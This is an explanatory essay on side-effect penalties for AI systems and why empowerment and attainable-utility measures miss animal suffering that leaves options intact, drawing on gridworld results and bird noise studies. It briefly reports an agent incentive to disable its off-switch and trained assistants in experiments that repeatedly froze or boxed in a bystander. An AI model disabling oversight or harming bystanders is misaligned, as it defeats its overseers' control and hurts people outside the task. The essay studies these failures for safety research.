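# Harms to animals that leave their behavioral options intact

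## What do empowerment and attainable-utility penalties measure?

An option-based penalty lowers an AI system's reward when the system changes what it, or another agent, is able to achieve. Nobody can list in advance every kind of damage a system might do while pursuing its goal, so researchers looked for one quantity that most damage would change, and the ability to achieve things was a natural candidate. The approach is especially attractive for animals because it does not require anyone to know what an animal wants. Its main weakness is that it misses harms that leave abilities intact.

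Suppose an AI system that runs an egg farm is told to cut the cooling bill. It installs a compressor against the outer wall of the hen house, and the compressor hums day and night. The hens can still reach the feeder, the drinker, the perches and the nest boxes in the same number of steps. If the hum harms them, it does so through their affective state, meaning the pleasant or unpleasant feelings an animal has, such as comfort, pain or fear. Nobody can observe these feelings directly, so animal scientists rely on welfare indicators, which are things they can measure in or around an animal and take as evidence of its affective state or health. One such indicator is the level of glucocorticoids, hormones such as cortisol and corticosterone that the body releases in response to stress. The penalties that AI researchers have developed use other quantities.

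### States, rewards and values

Most of this work models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, which is a full description of the world at that moment, for example that the hen is on the perch, the door is open and the compressor is running. The agent picks an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, or to every pair of state and action, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward. Reward here means only this number, which is unrelated to what an animal finds rewarding.

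A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives n steps from now is worth γⁿ today, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.729. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected total of discounted rewards an agent can get starting from that state. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. Attainable utility is another name for optimal value under a given reward function. It measures how much reward the agent could get, whether or not it ever tries to get it.

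### Empowerment

Empowerment needs no reward function at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out the measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had introduced in 2005, in the language of information theory. Start with the uncertainty, in bits, about which state an agent will end up in. Subtract the uncertainty that remains once somebody tells you which action the agent took. The difference is the mutual information between action and later state, and empowerment is the largest value it can take over all the ways in which the agent might distribute its choices:

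Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is the action, S′ the later state, p(a) the distribution over actions and H the uncertainty (entropy).

When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach. A hen that can get to four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the nest boxes are shut, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Unreliable control also lowers empowerment. If each choice took her to the intended place only half the time and to the next one along otherwise, four places would give 1 bit. At zero bits, nothing she does makes a difference she can perceive, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

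Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures potential control. A hen that sits on one perch all day scores the same as a hen that walks about, provided both could reach the same places. Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. In the n-step version, the "action" is a whole sequence of moves. The maze that first illustrated the measure has five possible moves per step, which makes 5ⁿ sequences, although only the distinct end positions count. Strictly, S′ is what the agent's sensors register, which for the hens includes the compressor's hum. But they hear the hum whatever they do, and a constant adds nothing to mutual information, so their empowerment is still 2 bits after the installation.

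Salge and his co-authors propose empowerment as a proxy for "preparedness", which is in turn a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and breeding. In the same chapter, they discuss pain as a different proxy for survival. A burned animal moves away because it feels pain, not because it has calculated its risk of death. Empowerment and pain may often change together, but nothing in the definition of empowerment requires them to.

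A penalty for lost empowerment can also miss some changes, because empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with the example of a machine that swaps a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase. In the hen house, a system could take away the nest boxes and open up an equally accessible bare corner without incurring a penalty, since the hens would still have four places to go and 2 bits of empowerment.

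### Attainable utility and reachability

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) keeps track of which ends are within reach as well as how many. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put forward, the designer supplies the main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, stand-in goals that may be entirely random. The system learns a Q-function for each of them. Before acting, it compares what each stand-in goal would be worth after the action with what it would be worth after doing nothing (the "no-op"), and adds up the differences:

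Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Since reward functions have no natural unit, the penalty needs a yardstick. One choice is the total attainable utility under inaction:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The system then maximises a corrected reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ sets how cautious the system is. For example, three auxiliary goals might have attainable utilities of 10, 8 and 2 if the system does nothing, and 9, 8 and 3 if it takes a certain action. The penalty is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the scale is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20, so at λ = 0.67 the penalty reduces the action's reward by 0.67 × 2/20 = 0.067.

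Random goals are supposed to help because many goals depend on the same abilities. A broken machine tool, for example, obstructs nearly every goal that involves the tool, so a system that keeps its ability to pursue many random goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have specified. Turner and his co-authors wanted designers who had misspecified a reward function to be able to notice and correct the mistake while the corrected goal was still achievable.

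Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and her co-authors proposed, uses states in place of goals. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the best expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the trip takes, so at γ = 0.9 a state two steps away has reachability 0.81 and an unreachable one has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y, comparing the current state s with a baseline state s′:

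d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The averaging addresses a flaw in an earlier kind of penalty, which measured only whether the system could get back to the baseline. That penalty reached its maximum with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases was penalized no more than breaking one. Under certain conditions, AUP includes relative reachability as a special case, with one auxiliary reward function per state that gives a reward of 1 when the system is in that state.

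### The baseline, and whether gains count

Both penalties compare the result of an action with a baseline situation, and the choice of baseline affects how the system behaves. The simplest baseline is the starting state. But the world also changes without the system's help, and a penalty measured against the starting state gives the system a reason to prevent those changes. In one test by Krakovna and her co-authors, the system took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. On a farm, the same kind of penalty would give a system a reason to stop a hen from eating a beetle, because that change is irreversible.

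A second option is the inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the system had never done anything. This removes the reason to interfere but introduces another fault, called offsetting. In one example, a system was rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. It moved the vase to safety, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so the system was penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole. The fault looks worse if the system frees a bird caught in netting and then puts it back.

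The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. It penalizes the system once, when the system acts. To catch delayed effects, the system has to simulate both branches some way into the future. Any penalty for the compressor therefore applies at the step when the system starts it, and a month of humming adds to that penalty only if the simulation includes it. Krakovna and her co-authors note a weakness of this baseline, which they prefer. For a system driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. A system that runs the ventilation of a sealed hen house is in a similar position, since the flock may die if it does nothing.

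The other choice is between decrease-only and absolute penalties. Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, while AUP also penalizes gains. That is why the third goal's rise from 2 to 3 in the example above added to the penalty, which would have been about half as large under a decrease-only rule. The argument for penalizing gains is that a system about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling its off-switch counts as an enormous gain in ability, which a decrease-only rule would not penalize. But Krakovna and her co-authors observe that an absolute penalty can also impede changes people want. If the penalty were based on hens' abilities, opening a door to a safe meadow would be penalized as much as closing it.

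The tests behind these claims were small. Turner and his co-authors used five small grid environments (gridworlds), with episodes of at most 20 steps and a default set of 30 random auxiliary rewards, though as few as five sufficed. Full AUP, with stepwise baseline, absolute penalty and a planning model, reached the best outcome in all five gridworlds. The decrease-only variant failed only the off-switch test. Relative reachability, which used the plain inaction baseline in these runs, failed that test and the vase test. A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, using a single auxiliary reward that a neural network had derived from random exploration. Side effects there were disturbances to patterns of green cells. In the most chaotic task, the AUP system caused 39% as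 many side effects as the same learner without the penalty and earned 111% as much reward. In another task, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaced the Q-functions with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted the weight λ during use, tightening it after each bad outcome.

### Whose abilities?

All the Q-functions in AUP belong to the AI system, even in the one gridworld of five where the system learns not to bump into a pacing human. On contact, the human disappears from the grid. The auxiliary rewards range over complete states of the grid, including the human's position, so the disappearance puts a whole class of states out of the system's reach and triggers the penalty. A crate that disappeared on contact would also trigger a penalty. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli explicitly state that they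 neither assume nor model another agent's presence. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) likewise write that AUP and reachability measures quantify what an action forecloses from the agent's own perspective, and they instead build a metric of other people's capacity to attain goals.

The two designs can assign very different penalties to the same act. Suppose the farm system shuts the hatch between the hen house and the yard. The system can reopen the hatch at any time, so its own attainable utilities hardly change and original AUP imposes almost no penalty. The hens cannot work the latch, so a penalty for reducing their empowerment would reflect the loss of the whole yard.

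Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, provide some evidence of how wide the gap can get. They put a person inside a vat on a gridworld, where smashing the vat frees the person but does irreversible damage. In the basic layout, a system with no penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only by accident, because the vat stood in its way. With an AUP-style side-effect penalty based on random rewards, the vat survived and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The rate rose to 99.8% when they added a separate term that values the trapped person's situation as if the agent were in it. The person was already in the vat when the system arrived, and a penalty for causing changes was never meant to create a duty of rescue. Still, the penalised system preserved occupied and empty vats at practically the same rate.

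*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) states the general point as a theorem. If neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the recipient, changing which outcomes are labeled harmful does not change what it learns. The theorem is close to a tautology, but it is useful here because it implies that a hen's fate can affect what the farm system learns only if the system's objective or inputs depend on that fate.

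### Measuring a bystander's loss

The most developed attempt to measure a third party's options concerns humans, or simulated ones. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, opened the question in November 2025, and a later version, by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, gives it a full definition. An assistant learns to help one user in a space that a bystander shares. Take the bystander's empowerment at each step and add it up over the run, with discounting. Do this once with a reference assistant and once with the trained one:

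Disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the discounted sum, and any result above zero counts as disempowerment. The reference in the experiments was an assistant that acts at random. Empowerment here is the "effective" kind, which drops the maximum from the formula and uses the mutual information under a given way of choosing actions. It was estimated from random moves over three steps.

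Yang and her co-authors generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, 100 for each level of assistant capability. They trained assistants on two objectives, maximising the user's empowerment and inferring the user's goal, and counted the layouts in which the bystander was left worse off.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
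| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant was rewarded for hurting anyone, and the bystander often lost in mundane ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there. The 96% comes from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and her co-authors suspect that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise around the user's goal, whereas the empowerment-maximising one already assumes that the bystander moves randomly and has less to gain from stopping it.

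These percentages are not estimates of rates on farms or in homes. They measure how often a bystander lost some control, not how much, and the procedure for generating layouts deliberately starts the user where boxes can hem it in, so that the assistant has something to do. The direction of the result seems solid, since the same layouts gave very different rates under different objectives. If an assistant that helps a human user can reduce a human bystander's control without intending to, one that serves a farmer could presumably do the same to a flock. However, the measurement is narrower than the word "disempowerment" may suggest. The estimate records only the bystander's position on the grid, so a noise that drove nobody from any square would leave it unchanged.

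As a remedy, Yang and her co-authors tried an assistant that maximises the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment-maximiser had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. There is no agreed way to set the weights, even between two people.

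### Why such measures appeal for animals

Many methods for teaching an AI system what to value start from people's instructions, ratings or stated preferences. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that some of the techniques proposed for instilling human values do not apply to nonhumans. A hen cannot state her preferences or correct a wrong guess about them. People can guess for her, but Anima International's *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* warns that animals' sense of what matters about themselves could be alien to ours, in which case a confident guess might be worse than none.

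A measure of options avoids this problem. To compute a hen's empowerment, an engineer needs a list of her possible actions, a description of what she can perceive, and a model of how her actions affect what she perceives. The calculation doesn't depend on her goals or, in principle, her species. Klyubin and his co-authors gave the sugar around a bacterium and social rank among chimpanzees as examples of situations that the same formula would treat alike. Many serious harms to animals, including cages, fences, drained ponds, broken wings and death, reduce the number of states an animal can bring about. A penalty for reducing an animal's empowerment would cover these harms without anyone having to list them.

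A model of the animal's actions is still necessary. Yang and her co-authors name this as an obstacle to their joint objective even with human bystanders, because the assistant may know too little about what each of them can do. A stockman could write an adequate list of actions in an afternoon for a hen in a house with four places to go. It is much less clear what the list should include for a bat that hunts by echo or a shoal of herring.

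## How can an animal suffer while its measured options stay the same?

Even if an engineer had a complete list of a hen's actions and an exact model of their effects, a penalty for reducing her options could miss her suffering. Empowerment, reachability and attainable utility all describe what an agent could bring about, and a hen can be in pain whatever she does. Each part of this argument depends on assumptions that fail for some kinds of suffering.

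### Relabeling the outcomes

The hen who can get to the feeder, the drinker, the perch and the nest box has 2 bits of empowerment. If she develops a constant pain that doesn't stop her from walking anywhere, her four outcomes become "at the feeder, in pain", "at the drinker, in pain" and so on. Entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are. If she picks among the four at random, each still has a probability of ¼, so H(S′) remains 2 bits. Her choice still determines where she ends up, so H(S′ | A) remains 0 and her empowerment remains 2 bits.

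The same holds for any one-to-one relabeling. Let f give each old outcome its new description, with no two old outcomes sharing a new one. Then for every action a and outcome s:

P(f(S′) = f(s) | a) = P(S′ = s | a)

Therefore I(A; f(S′)) = I(A; S′) however she distributes her choices, so the maximum also stays the same. For outcomes that vary continuously, such as a position in a yard, the appendix to *Estimating Mutual Information* derives the same result for smooth maps with a unique inverse, and *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves it for continuous maps that never send two points to the same place.

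Intermittent pain also leaves her empowerment unchanged. Suppose she is in pain at random half the time, whatever she does. There are then eight outcomes, and H(S′) rises to 3 bits. But knowing her action doesn't reveal whether she is in pain, so H(S′ | A) rises to 1 bit and the difference is still 2 bits. Or suppose a faulty wire shocks her only at the feeder. Eating now hurts, but the four outcomes are still distinct, so she still has 2 bits. She would presumably eat less, but this wouldn't change her empowerment, because, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, empowerment does not depend on how the agent actually chooses among its actions.

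The argument assumes that the relabeling is one-to-one and that the hen's control stays equally reliable. Her empowerment would fall if pain left her unable to tell the feeder from the drinker, because two outcomes would merge, or if a sore foot often made her miss her target. The result therefore covers only suffering that leaves movement and perception intact, and only evidence from real animals can show how much suffering does.

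On a real farm, an AI system would probably have to estimate empowerment with a neural network, which could make the omission harder to repair. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that learn to maximize their own empowerment. Such an agent learns a set of skills, and a second model learns to guess, from an earlier and a later state, which skill the agent used. The paper proves that the internal descriptions of states learned this way can omit every feature irrelevant to control, so two spots in a maze that differ only in wall color can get the same description. A spot beside an open door gets a different description from one beside a locked door, because the open door gives the agent more control.

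This helps a robot by filtering out distractions, and in the experiments it led to substantially higher rewards under severe noise. But a pain that a hen cannot influence is formally no different from the color of the walls. The theorems are about an agent's own empowerment, so applying them to a network that estimates a hen's empowerment from outside is an extrapolation. Still, such training would not reward the network for encoding her pain, and a designer who later wanted to penalize pain might find no trace of it in the network's descriptions.

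Krakovna and colleagues used a dish of sushi and a vase to illustrate how one outcome can replace another. Constant pain is an extreme case of this, because it replaces all four of the hen's outcomes at once. Relative reachability checks states one at a time, so it would detect the change if its states recorded the hen's pain. But it would then penalize a permanent cure just as much, because the cure would make the painful states unreachable.

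### Goals that leave pain out

Attainable utility depends on reward functions, which could in principle include pain. Suppose they don't, and an auxiliary reward function gives 1 point when the hen reaches the feeder, two steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, her attainable utility is 0.9² = 0.81. If she is in pain but walks as fast as before, she can still reach the feeder in two steps, so the value is still 0.81. Her pain doesn't change the total reward from any route she could take, so the highest total stays the same.

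This is true of any reward function that depends only on where animals and objects are. Adding more such functions doesn't help, because each one adds a difference of zero. In the gridworlds where Turner and his colleagues tested AUP, a state was an arrangement of things on a grid and contained nothing that could represent pain, so every reward function depended only on that arrangement. This would not hold for a penalty whose state description included the animal's physiology.

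Krakovna and colleagues list a related gap among the open problems with their measure. Discounted reachability depends on how long it takes to reach a state, but not on any penalties along the way. Their example is a state that is one step away, but the step carries a large negative reward. For a hen, the state might be reaching a feeder behind a strip of hot floor. At γ = 0.9, the feeder has a reachability of 0.9 whether the floor is cool or burning. They suggest adding a term for such penalties, which would require someone to decide how bad the step is for the hen.

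### Harm undergone and ability lost

Suppose the farm's new compressor runs for 100 hours and then stops, without leaving any lasting effect such as damaged hearing, stress or a learned fear of the wall. Real noise may well have lasting effects, but the idealized case is useful because it separates suffering from measured options, which usually change together.

The total harm to a hen is the sum of how bad each hour is for her, so 100 hours with a badness of 1 each (an invented unit) add up to 100. Her lost ability is the difference, at a given moment, between what she could achieve with the compressor running and what she could have achieved without it. If only the places she can reach count, that difference is 0 in every hour, and the sum over all 100 hours is still 0. Once the compressor stops, the hen house is exactly as it would have been without it.

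An animal can also lose options without suffering. If the system shuts the hatch to the yard overnight while the flock is asleep, the hens lose many of their options, but probably none of them suffers.

The calculation changes if the state description includes whether the house is quiet. The result then depends on whether the measure discounts delays and on whose abilities it covers. The table shows the reachability of silence, with one step per hour. In the baseline the house is already silent, so the value is always 1 and any lower figure is a loss.

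| Hours since the noise began | Hours of noise endured | Hen, no discount | Hen, γ = 0.99 | AI system, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a discount, a state counts as fully reachable if the agent is certain to get there eventually. Silence is certain to return, so it counts as fully reachable. Krakovna and colleagues point out that undiscounted relative reachability penalizes only irreversible changes. The measure still deserves serious consideration because, when paired with the plain inaction baseline, it was among the combinations that did best across their test environments.

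With a discount, the hen's figures do show a loss. It is largest at the start and falls to zero by the end, even though the total noise she has endured keeps growing. The loss measures how long she must wait for silence, so a faint hum and a siren of the same length would produce identical figures. A designer who used the discounted version, computed it for the hens and included sound in the state would get at least some penalty for starting the compressor. But the original penalties measure the AI system's abilities, and the system can switch the compressor off within one step, so its loss is 0.01.

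### A metric that is neutral between goals

A measure built on goals might seem better placed to register suffering, since not being in pain is presumably one of the things a hen wants. The metric of human power that Heitzig and Potham propose is the most careful attempt of this kind. They define a goal as a set of states in which it counts as attained. For each goal g, the capability C_g(s) is the discounted probability, between 0 and 1, that a person in state s will attain it. Individual power, in bits, is

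I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits.

This formula follows from a list of axioms. One of them, neutrality, requires that power depend only on the frequency distribution of capabilities across the set of goals. It matters how many goals a person can attain and how reliably, but not which goals they are.

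The paper is about humans, but we can apply its formula to the hen. Suppose she has eight possible goals, which are to be in each of the four places without pain and in each of them with pain. She is on the perch, the other places are one step away, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. While she is healthy and cannot hurt herself, her capabilities are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 for the four painless goals and 0 for the four painful ones. Her power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.81), or about 1.78 bits. When the constant pain begins, her capabilities become 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 for the painful goals and 0 for the painless ones. These are the same eight numbers in a different order, so her power is still about 1.78 bits.

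The result requires the goal set to contain both the painful and the pain-free version of each place. A designer could instead use five goals, the four places and "free of pain". Leaving the discount aside, pain would then reduce the hen's power from log₂ 5 to log₂ 4 (about 2.32 bits to 2). The axioms permit this. They require every state to belong to at least one goal, and the four places already cover the painful states. However, a designer who includes "free of pain" and leaves out "in pain" has made a judgment about what is good for hens.

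Heitzig and Potham worry that a goal set picked by the designer could distort the metric, so in an appendix they propose making every possible state a goal. The set then automatically includes both versions of each place, provided the states distinguish them. Under some further assumptions about how people act, the power formula simplifies to a recursion that contains only transition probabilities, the discount factor and ζ, so it has no term that could distinguish a painful state from a painless one.

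Heitzig and Potham deliberately made their metric neutral. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can infer them reliably, so they wanted a metric that an AI system could compute without knowing those goals. They expect a system that maximizes the metric to protect people from harm, but only because harm can disempower people later. If such a system could give someone the means to hurt themselves, it would weigh the temporary gain in power against the possible later loss. An injury that hurts for a week but disables nobody and heals completely would add nothing to that loss.

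They also suggest a compromise, in which the system learns what people want and weights the goals accordingly. If each of the hen's painless goals were weighted 99 times as heavily as its painful twin, constant pain would lower her measured options by log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. This would repair the metric, but somebody would have to supply the ratio, and the metric was attractive for animals because nobody had to. Choosing a ratio is easy for severe pain, since almost any lopsided one would do, but much harder for a hum in the wall.

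### Replies from the designers of these measures

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argues that an event has an impact on an agent when it changes how well the agent can get what it cares about, however little else changes in the world. Alex Turner, lead author on the AUP papers, wrote it under his LessWrong username. He rejects the premise that impact is a matter of places and objects. His counterexamples to a rival theory, which tied impact to changes in the identity of objects, include torture, heartbreak, dizziness, losing one's keys and being locked in a room.

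By this standard, the hum affects the hens if they mind it. Suppose a hen's own reward function gives her 1 point for every hour of quiet, with γ = 0.99. An undisturbed future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. At the start of a 100-hour noise that she cannot stop, the most she can attain is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100, or about 37 points. Her attainable utility has fallen by 63 points, although she can still walk everywhere. The reply therefore answers the objection that auxiliary goals leave out pain, and it also addresses the 100-hour noise and neutrality between goals. It does not affect the relabeling argument, because empowerment contains no reward function to correct.

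This account is hard to turn into a working penalty. In the comments on the post, a reader called riceissa objected that an AI system would need a detailed understanding of human values to compute impact in this sense. TurnTrout replied that the theory describes why people find things impactful and is not yet a proposal for what to build. He agreed that inferring effects on people directly seems hard, and suggested looking for a design that doesn't require it. That design was AUP, which uses the system's own attainable utilities.

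Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, defended the move by citing the AUP paper's finding that the system tends to keep its ability to optimize the correct reward function even when that function is not in the auxiliary set. This may well be true, but it doesn't protect the hens. If the correct goal is a quiet hen house, a system that can switch off the compressor keeps its ability to pursue that goal throughout the 100 hours it leaves the compressor on. A third commenter, Rafael Harth, suspected that nobody could quantify impact properly without first formalizing qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

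In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, TurnTrout (2020) offers a different defense, arguing that the worst harms do reduce ability. He distinguishes objective catastrophes, which leave agents with many different goals less able to achieve them, from value-specific ones, which are bad only for agents with particular values. In his example of a value-specific catastrophe, someone ties a shoe, which is bad for an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever done so. He thinks most human catastrophes are objective. He points out that psychological trauma would ruin people's ability to build red cubes, look reliably at blue things and survive, even though it could leave trout and AI systems unaffected.

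This reply challenges the relabeling argument's assumption that suffering leaves control intact. The reply is plausible for suffering severe enough to disable an animal, but it fails for the 100-hour noise, which by stipulation doesn't disable any animal.

TurnTrout also gives a reason to worry less about temporary harms. He argues that much of what people care about seems to add up over time and space, so a bad event somewhere else does not prevent anyone from improving things here. If human values were more delicate, learning of a single past event could partly ruin the universe for us forever, which he finds unrealistic. Martín Soto, commenting on the post, found it realistic enough given how people regard events like the Holocaust, and added that past harms might add up to more than later goods could outweigh.

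Soto seems right that, if value adds up over time, the 100 bad hours still count toward the total even when good hours follow. TurnTrout was asking whether humanity could still build a good future after some event, and he assumed people would have the resources and competence to do so. Hens have no such power over their future. For a chicken slaughtered at six weeks, 100 hours is about a tenth of its life.

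In the same discussion, Andrew Jacob Sauer pointed out that an asteroid strike would be an objective catastrophe even though it would also end all torture, so a definition based on lost control puts a dead world in the same category as a tortured one. TurnTrout agreed that a catastrophe in his sense need not be the worst possible outcome. The same problem arises with individual animals. If a vet puts down a hen in untreatable pain, the hen's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0, but if a system keeps her alive and in pain, it stays at 2. A penalty on lost empowerment would therefore apply to the euthanasia and not to the pain.

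Charlie Steiner argued that a powerful agent that avoids only objective catastrophes still has an incentive to cause outcomes that are terrible for humans in particular. TurnTrout replied that he had not meant anyone to optimize directly for the absence of objective catastrophes. But an AI system penalized for reducing hens' options does optimize against that penalty. Suppose a farm system can save the same amount by closing half the house to the hens or by installing a cheap, loud compressor. Without the penalty it might do either, but the penalty leads it to install the compressor, whose noise harms the hens without reducing their measured options.

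Jake Cannell, who advocates AI systems that maximize the empowerment of others ("external empowerment"), has acknowledged that such a system would try to keep people alive and wealthy but might give their pain less weight than we would like. He argues that nearly all long-term goals depend on the same things, such as health, knowledge and money, so a system can serve those goals without knowing them. This argument doesn't cover pain, which is bad while it lasts even if it affects no later goal. For the short term, he would have the system learn people's values directly, and *Blog post review* gives the full name of his proposal as "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". People can tell such a system when something hurts, but to learn how a hum affects a hen, it would need evidence from her body and behavior.

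## What does chronic noise do to animals that stay where they are?

In the idealized case of the 100-hour compressor, noise harmed the hens without changing what they could do. Biologists have tested how close real noise comes to this by playing recordings to animals, mostly birds, and measuring their weight, hormones and breeding success.

Noise can drive an animal away, mask sounds it relies on, or stress it while it stays. These effects differ under an option-based penalty. An animal that leaves loses the use of a place. An animal that can't hear its mate or young can still go everywhere, but it has lost some control over what happens to it. An animal that stays and hears what it needs to, but is stressed, has lost no options, so its situation resembles that of the hens.

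Comparing animals near roads with animals far from them cannot isolate the effects of noise, because roads also bring vehicles, pollution and changes in vegetation. For example, *A before–after control–impact assessment to understand the potential impacts of highway construction* followed golden-cheeked warblers, an endangered songbird, at three sites in Texas before, during and after highway construction, and found no differences in breeding productivity. But the construction site was no louder than the site beside an ordinary highway, and the third site, which had neither traffic nor construction, may have differed from the other two in more than noise.

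Playback experiments avoid most of this problem. Most report sound in dB(A), or decibels weighted to match human hearing. Ordinary conversation is about 60 dB(A), and each increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy.

### A road without cars

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Effects of Traffic Noise* (2013), McClure, Ware and colleagues set up half a kilometer of speakers at a site in southern Idaho where migrating songbirds stop in autumn. They alternated four days of traffic noise with four days of quiet. Bird numbers fell by more than a quarter when the noise was on, and some species avoided the area almost completely. Numbers at a nearby control site showed no such pattern.

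A bird that avoids the speakers can still fly near them, so a penalty based on empowerment might record no loss even as a quarter of the birds disappeared. Only a measure based on where birds actually go would detect the lost habitat.

The same team then looked at the birds that stayed. *A Phantom Road Experiment Reveals Traffic Noise is an Invisible Source* (Ware, McClure and colleagues, 2015) found that 31% of the bird community avoided the speakers, and that overall body condition among the remaining birds fell by one standard deviation. Body condition is roughly how heavy a bird is for its size. If it follows a bell curve, a drop of that size takes an average bird down to about the 16th percentile. The noise was not especially loud. It measured 48 dB(A) where the team caught the birds, 11 decibels above the level without playback.

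A stopover is useful to a migrating bird only if it can refuel there. Ware's (2014) master's thesis on the experiment, *Traffic Noise Decreases Body Condition and Stopover Efficiency of Migrating Songbirds*, reported that noise nearly halved the birds' ability to gain body condition. The birds that kept away were not necessarily the ones the noise harmed most. MacGillivray's warblers stayed, but their condition worsened more than that of any other species, according to Mongabay's *Noise an invisible threat that harms wildlife degrades habitats* (2015).

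The birds that stayed may not have been typical. If thin birds lacked the energy to fly on, average condition would fall even if the noise harmed none of them. McClure, Ware and colleagues (2017), in *Noise from a Phantom Road Experiment Alters the Age Structure*, found some selection by age, since first-year birds seemed to avoid the speakers more than adults did. However, condition fell in both age groups, so the change in ages can't explain the whole drop. Noise may also have changed how easy the birds were to catch. The slower gain in condition is harder to attribute to thin birds staying behind, so a real effect of noise is the more likely explanation.

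### Grouse on their display grounds

Male greater sage-grouse gather in the early morning on display grounds called leks. Blickley, Word and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Chronic Noise Is Related to Elevated Fecal Corticosteroid Metabolites*, matched 16 leks in Wyoming into eight pairs by size and location. On one lek of each pair, they played recordings from a natural gas field day and night, from late winter to the end of April. Four leks got recordings of a drilling rig, at 56 dB(A) measured 16 meters away, and four got recordings of passing trucks, which peaked at about 52 dB(A). The other lek in each pair had dummy speakers and visits that imitated battery changes.

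Male attendance fell by an average of 29% on leks with drilling noise and 73% on leks with road noise, compared with the quiet leks paired with them. To study the males that remained, the team collected droppings over two seasons and measured residues of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in birds. Samples from noisy leks averaged 119.9 nanograms per gram, about 16% more than the 103.2 in samples from quiet leks.

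These males could still display, feed and fly away. The speakers were small, so the noise hardly spread beyond the lek. If the hormone level reflects stress, these birds were stressed even though they kept nearly all their options.

Blickley and her co-authors point out that selective departure could produce the same result. If males with low hormone levels left more readily, the average among those that stayed would rise even if no bird's own level changed. In that case, the increase should have been larger on the leks with road noise, which drove away far more males than drilling noise did. Hormone levels on the two kinds of lek were similar, which counts mildly against this explanation. With only four pairs for each kind of noise, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

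### When noise hides other sounds

A modest rise in background noise can remove most of the area over which an animal hears. If the background gets 10 decibels louder, a call has to be ten times as intense to stand out as well as before. Because a call's intensity falls with the square of distance, the caller has to be √10, or about 3.2, times closer. A bird that could hear an alarm call from 100 meters away now hears it only from about 32 meters, and the area within earshot shrinks to a tenth of its former size. Kleist, Guralnick and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic anthropogenic noise disrupts glucocorticoid signaling and has multiple effects on fitness*, give the same figure, a 90% loss of listening area for every 10 dB(A). By this arithmetic, the 11 decibels of the phantom road removed about 92% of the birds' listening area, at least for sounds at the pitch of traffic.

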